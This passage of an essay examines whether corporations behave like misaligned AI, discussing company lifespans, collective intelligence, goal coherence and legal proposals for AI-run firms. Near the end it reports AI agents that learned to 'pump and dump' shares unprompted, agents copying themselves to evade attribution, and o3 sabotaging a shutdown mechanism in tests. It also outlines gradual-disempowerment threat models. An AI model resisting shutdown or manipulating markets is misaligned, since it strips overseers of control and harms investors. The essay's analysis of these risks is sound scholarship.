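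Stross calls corporations "hive superorganisms, like bees or ants" and compares employees to the interchangeable cells of a body, much as Gibson's character Case does when he thinks about the zaibatsus. But Gibson's name doesn't appear in Stross's talk, in Frase's reply or in the LessWrong post. It is also missing from the widely quoted passages of Stross's 2010 essay, of Kuipers and of Ted Chiang, who made a similar comparison the same month as Stross's talk. Stross has very probably read *Neuromancer*, but nothing in these texts shows that he took the idea from it. He quotes a much older source, the lawyer Stewart Kyd, who in the 1790s defined a corporation as a body with "perpetual succession under an artificial form".

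The two writers also use the hive for different purposes. Case wants to know why nobody can kill a zaibatsu, and he doesn't discuss its goals. Stross is interested in a corporation's goals and readily accepts that companies can die. The character in *Neuromancer* most like a paperclip maximiser is Wintermute, which kills people to reach a goal it didn't choose and can't explain.

### The car industry

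Stross's main example is the motor car. Mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, which need access to the land the oil comes from, and "before you know it" there is an occupation force in Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. Cars also bring jaywalking laws and planning rules that encourage suburbs, where buses and trams work badly, so alternatives to the car decline. Companies pay lobbyists to get the laws they want, and pay bribes when they can get away with it. Stross cites a World Health Organization figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year and calls these deaths side effects of the effort "to sell you a new car".

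He concedes that the car industry alone "isn't a pure paperclip maximizer", and sees the outline of one only when he adds oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. This weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. The combination has no legal personality, board or stated goal, so the example doesn't support the premises about corporate personhood and a company's aims. It shows businesses whose pursuit of profit adds up to something none of them planned, and Frase's account of capital fits that better than a single slow AI does.

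Stross's example of Ernest Marples also supports Krugman. Marples was the British transport minister who oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines in the 1960s while road building surged, and he made a fortune from shares in a motorway construction company. His pursuit of personal gain explains the episode at least as well as the idea that the company was pursuing its own ends through him.

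Stross calls regulation the usual way of keeping corporate paperclip maximisers from running amok, and credits legal requirements for the safety of modern cars. He thinks regulation fails in two main ways. Regulators often come from the industries they regulate, as when a former Verizon lawyer took charge of the American communications regulator. The law is also slow, and he notes that Uber had been expanding for eight years before a European court ruled that it was a taxi service. Gibson had complained in *Google’s Earth* that new technologies leave legislation "in the dust". Stross turns this complaint into a warning that rules that struggle with slow AIs will do worse against software, which moves faster.

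He applies this warning to the web, and thinks the decision around 1995 to pay for it with advertising was a disastrous mistake. Advertisers then had to maximise attention, and fear and anger hold attention as well as pleasure does. The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow accepts the comparison with AI but rejects this history. In Boing Boing (2017), he argues that financial deregulation had already led companies to put growth first, so websites that charged readers tiny sums would have tried just as hard to grab their attention. If he is right, changing what a company gets paid for won't help much while the pressure to grow remains.

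### Opposite lessons

Chiang, another science fiction writer, had published his version on BuzzFeed on 18 December 2017, days before Stross spoke. When a reader of the talk asked who had copied whom, Stross answered that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk and had been writing about the subject since 2010.

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Musk's example of an AI that is set to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more of them. Chiang thinks the story appeals to technology executives because it describes their own companies, which pursue growth without the insight to ask whether they should. The executives have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". On this reading, fear of AI is largely fear of capitalism in disguise, and corporations are the ones that need to recognise what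 they are doing.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agrees that companies resemble future AIs. Both are non-human optimisers, he says, and both can know what people value without having any reason to act on it. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline friendships, because it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to use the knowledge. He rejects the conclusion that worrying about AI is therefore absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist. He adds that the worry began with Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, not with Silicon Valley's billionaires.

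Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and didn't need to prove AI safe. That may be a fair description of Chiang's purpose, but Alexander is right that if companies show that a powerful goal-seeker can ignore what people care about, they make the fear of AI a little more reasonable.

The comparison can also support optimism about AI. Brin (2016), also a science fiction novelist, counts states and corporations among the "artificial intelligences" that people already live with, and says that only competition has kept them accountable. He would have AIs hold one another accountable in the same way. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been "a great force for good", and expects intelligent machines to compete for resources too. This optimism depends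 on no competitor getting so far ahead that the others can't check it. Stross's point about captured regulators is a reason to doubt that this condition always holds, even among companies.

Tom Slee (2023), who writes about technology, reverses the comparison in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* He complains that people think of AI too much as an organism, and suggests that a large language model might be more like a corporation. Anyone debating whether an AI should have rights could then start with the non-human entities that already have them.

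Writers still use the idea. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, applies it to data and education, and says that Stross's talk made him rethink the subject. That November, Doctorow (2025) described a corporation as an "immortal sinister colony organism that uses humans as gut flora". This wording is closer to Gibson's than anything in Stross's talk, though Doctorow describes people as bacteria inside the organism rather than as its cells.

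Doctorow made the political use of the comparison explicit in April 2026, after debating the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Bengio wants an international effort to develop AI as an open and auditable public good, because he expects it to become superhuman and dangerous. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow replies that artificial life forms have already escaped human control, and that they are "limited liability corporations". He doesn't believe that AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so, but he asks people who fear it to first help him build open digital infrastructure to break the power of the technology companies. In return, he will help them fight their "evil god" if it is still coming. Someone who thinks corporations are the likeliest builders of a dangerous AI could readily accept this offer, but someone who expects that AI within a few years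 would have little reason to agree to deal with the companies first.

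## Does a corporation behave like a misaligned AI?

Whether Doctorow's bargain makes sense depends partly on how closely real companies resemble the AI his opponents fear. That AI would keep itself running, outthink anyone who tried to stop it and never abandon its goal. We have good evidence on how long companies survive, but the evidence on how clever and single-minded they are is thinner, and much of it is argument from examples.

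### How long companies last

Stross told his Leipzig audience that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017, "largely due to predation". Such figures are hard to interpret because a company that shrinks can drop out of the index but stay in business.

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 26,561 companies listed in North America at some time between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them. Among companies that were born and died within the period, half had gone after about seven years, but this figure underestimates lifespans because it leaves out the survivors. Three methods that allow for the survivors gave half-lives of 10.5 to 12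 years, and the researchers take about ten years as typical.

They also found that a company's risk of disappearing in the coming year hardly depends on its age. If the risk is constant and the half-life is ten years, half of the remaining companies disappear each decade, so one in 64 lasts sixty years, or six half-lives.

This sum is probably too pessimistic about old companies. One of the curves that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their data levels off with about 7.5% of companies surviving, and on that curve roughly one in twelve lasts sixty years. Their own estimate for a full century is more pessimistic than the sum. It uses a yearly risk of 0.1, which corresponds to a half-life of seven years instead of ten, and predicts that of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would last a hundred years and none would last two hundred. A ten-year half-life predicts nearly 100,000 survivors after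 one century and about 95 after two, which fits better with the existence of firms that are centuries old. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi, for example, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

Perpetual succession therefore permits a company to live forever, but very few come close. Still, the way companies end fits Gibson's idea of the immortal corporation better than the half-life does. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the deaths in the sample, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. In *Neuromancer*, Case thinks a zaibatsu survives through its posts and its records, and a buyer often takes over both. A merged company may lose little more than its name and stock market listing.

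The mergers also support Stross's remark about predation, but unlike an animal's prey, a listed company usually cannot be taken over unless its shareholders agree, and they agree because someone pays them. A paperclip maximiser would resist any sale that meant fewer paperclips. A company's risk of death does not change with age, which is also hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. If companies became steadily better at protecting themselves, older ones would be safer, unless some other effect of age cancelled out the improvement.

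It isn't clear that company lives in general are getting shorter, although Stross's figures imply it. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a paper on start-ups, reports that firms founded between 1947 and 1954 died off faster than firms founded since 1994. Both trends could be real, because start-ups are very different from the large companies in stock indexes.

### What a company is good at

How clever a company can be depends on whether its staff can divide up the work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a reference site on AI risk, gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could because different teams can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had set out to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than find its strongest player and let that person play alone. Garry Kasparov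 once won a chess game against "the World", a crowd who chose their moves together over the internet.

Asking everyone for an idea and keeping the best one helps a little. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 independent ideas will lie, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so having ten times the staff improves the best idea only modestly. Real firms do worse, since colleagues tend to think alike and a manager still has to recognise the best idea.

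AISafety.info, an introductory site, reaches a similar conclusion using Bostrom's distinction between collective, speed and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind. They can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity. One reader replied that many ordinary minds, if organised well enough, might work like one much greater mind. Nobody has proved this impossible, but the Kasparov game is some evidence against it.

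According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are often worse at it than their own smartest employee. Few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company also can't do much to improve its employees' brains. When it tries to reform itself, it is more likely to add bureaucracy than to get better executives.

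The Go example is now out of date. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. So a very large company achieved superhuman Go by building a machine to play it. The limits Arbital describes apply to companies that rely on human thinking.

Speed is another of those limits. A firm with more lawyers can review more contracts in a week, but no number of lawyers can read one contract in a second. Software can do each step quickly and also run in many copies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The system consisted of 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents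 solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If they all ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century's worth, in less than four days.

No employer could find 10,000 specialists in these equations, let alone start them all on the same afternoon. But the agents may have succeeded because each was very good, not because there were so many, and the two figures don't show which. They do show that how much mathematics a company can do is no longer limited by how fast it can hire people or how fast they think.

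### Divided purposes

Arbital's other main objection is that people who work for a company want things besides its profits, and they can go to prison. An executive who could raise earnings by breaking the law may decline, because the executive would face prosecution while the shareholders took most of the gain. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, Arbital argues, the employees who arranged the killing would take the greatest legal risks for only part of the reward, even if the company benefited.

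For the same reason, a company is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips. Its directors, staff and shareholders live in the world and would object. Arbital grants that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but says that even their employees might balk at becoming paperclips. As the tobacco example shows, this protection only covers harms that would reach people inside the company, and selling cigarettes to strangers did not. Divided motives also don't always make a firm safer. In the company failures that Krugman blamed on kleptocrats, the executives' private interests were the problem.

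The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to measure singleness of purpose. He doubted the usual assumption that a more intelligent machine pursues its goal more consistently, since people are intelligent and often sabotage themselves. He recruited scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well one fixed goal explains what the thing does. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

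The more intelligent one group judged an entry to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This was true in every category, including organisations. If the rankings are right, more intelligent companies tend to be less like a paperclip maximiser.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot, and the coherence rankings are its weak point. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. They may also have rated intelligent things as less coherent because the reasons for their behavior are harder to follow. A less coherent agent can still be more dangerous if it is more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective power is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies consistently. If a company becomes ten times as capable while that share halves, it is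 still five times as effective.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error. If the right answer is A and a model always says B, its error is all bias. If it says B, then D, then C, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

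The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

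The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the paper's definition of coherence. A model that almost never errs could score as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and the score would reveal little about whether it can pursue a goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, members of the research team conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, but they stood by the finding about longer reasoning. Another commenter thought the survey had still measured something real, citing Google as more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees.

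When the researchers averaged the answers from several attempts in the experiments, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. Similarly, an organisation that has several people check each decision removes random mistakes but keeps any that everyone shares. A firm staffed by copies of one AI might therefore pursue a wrong goal more steadily than a single copy would, at least where it can check decisions before acting on them.

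The experiments also used tasks with a correct answer, such as multiple-choice questions and software tests, so there was little risk of training a model towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate when people specify the goal badly. Stross's complaint about companies concerns badly specified goals, so he can take little reassurance from the results.

### When software replaces the staff

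Most limits on companies come from the people inside them, and a company can replace those people. In the 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander takes this idea to its extreme with an imagined firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to drive her child to football. The firm replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business, and each change increases profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms.

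In *Neuromancer*, Marie-France wanted AIs to make her family's decisions, but the family would still have been there to benefit. In Alexander's final stage, nobody is there to benefit. He describes a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other indefinitely without a human customer.

Alexander gives a good reason to doubt that things would go so far. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next to sell to those companies, and people own the shares at the bottom of the chain, so a closed loop could form only by accident. But if the companies in each layer slightly misjudge what their customers want, a firm a hundred layers away could be doing something nobody wants. He mentions two pricing programs that pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million, which presumably neither seller intended.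 He also thinks his scenario is too tame to be the real future, because a superintelligent AI would probably arrive before such an economy developed.

The scenario is worrying even without a closed loop. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower version, "gradual disempowerment", in which no AI has to rebel or seize power. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, firms and governments depend on people less and have less reason to give them what they want. A company that has grown rich by replacing people with AI can also use its money to influence the laws that might restrain it.

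The protections Arbital describes would weaken in the same way. An automated firm has no employee who might refuse an order or inform the police, and no director who fears prison. Competitors, courts and customers would remain, though Alexander expects courts to struggle. He imagines a ride-sharing program that pays anyone who supplies it with computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the program would keep running unless the police also arrested every driver and passenger.

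In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose to address the problem by giving AIs a kind of company to run. They start from the difficulty of knowing which AI did what. An agent might copy itself seventeen times, hire other companies' models and delete them an hour later. Even a trained agent with a clear task may find its own way to break the rules. They cite an experiment in which AI agents that had learned to trade shares began to "pump and dump", driving up a price to sell at the top, although nobody had asked them to.

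The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person like any other company. Identifiable people would have to own it, but AIs would manage it. By contrast, the law of Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be human. Every action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so a court could trace it to the owners and hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

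Arbel and colleagues also want to deter the AIs themselves. They argue that nearly any goal requires money and computing power, and an A-corp would hold both. Its AI managers would therefore share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and would avoid crimes that might lose them their assets. Careless A-corps would lose their resources and die out. Over time, the law would be dealing with stable agents that have consistent goals and respond to penalties. An AI's need for resources, which arguments about instrumental convergence usually treat as a danger, would thus give courts a way to deter it.

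Some AIs do seem to respond to the threat of loss. Arbel and colleagues report tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they would never run again. But an AI that disables its off switch might also resist a court order, and threatening to seize its computers works only while somebody can seize them.

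The proposal would also remove the protection described on Arbital for ordinary companies. If every manager of an A-corp shares its goal, nobody inside has a reason to hold back when the goal is harmful. Arbel and colleagues could answer that a shifting group of agents with no fixed identity is worse, because the law can't deter it. That answer is persuasive for fraud or negligence, where a court can take away more than the A-corp gained, but much weaker for an A-corp that expects to escape the courts.

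Their claim that badly governed A-corps will die out conflicts with the evidence on company deaths. If poor governance regularly killed companies, the badly governed ones would die first, and the survivors' risk of dying would fall as they aged. Daepp and colleagues found no such decline among listed companies.
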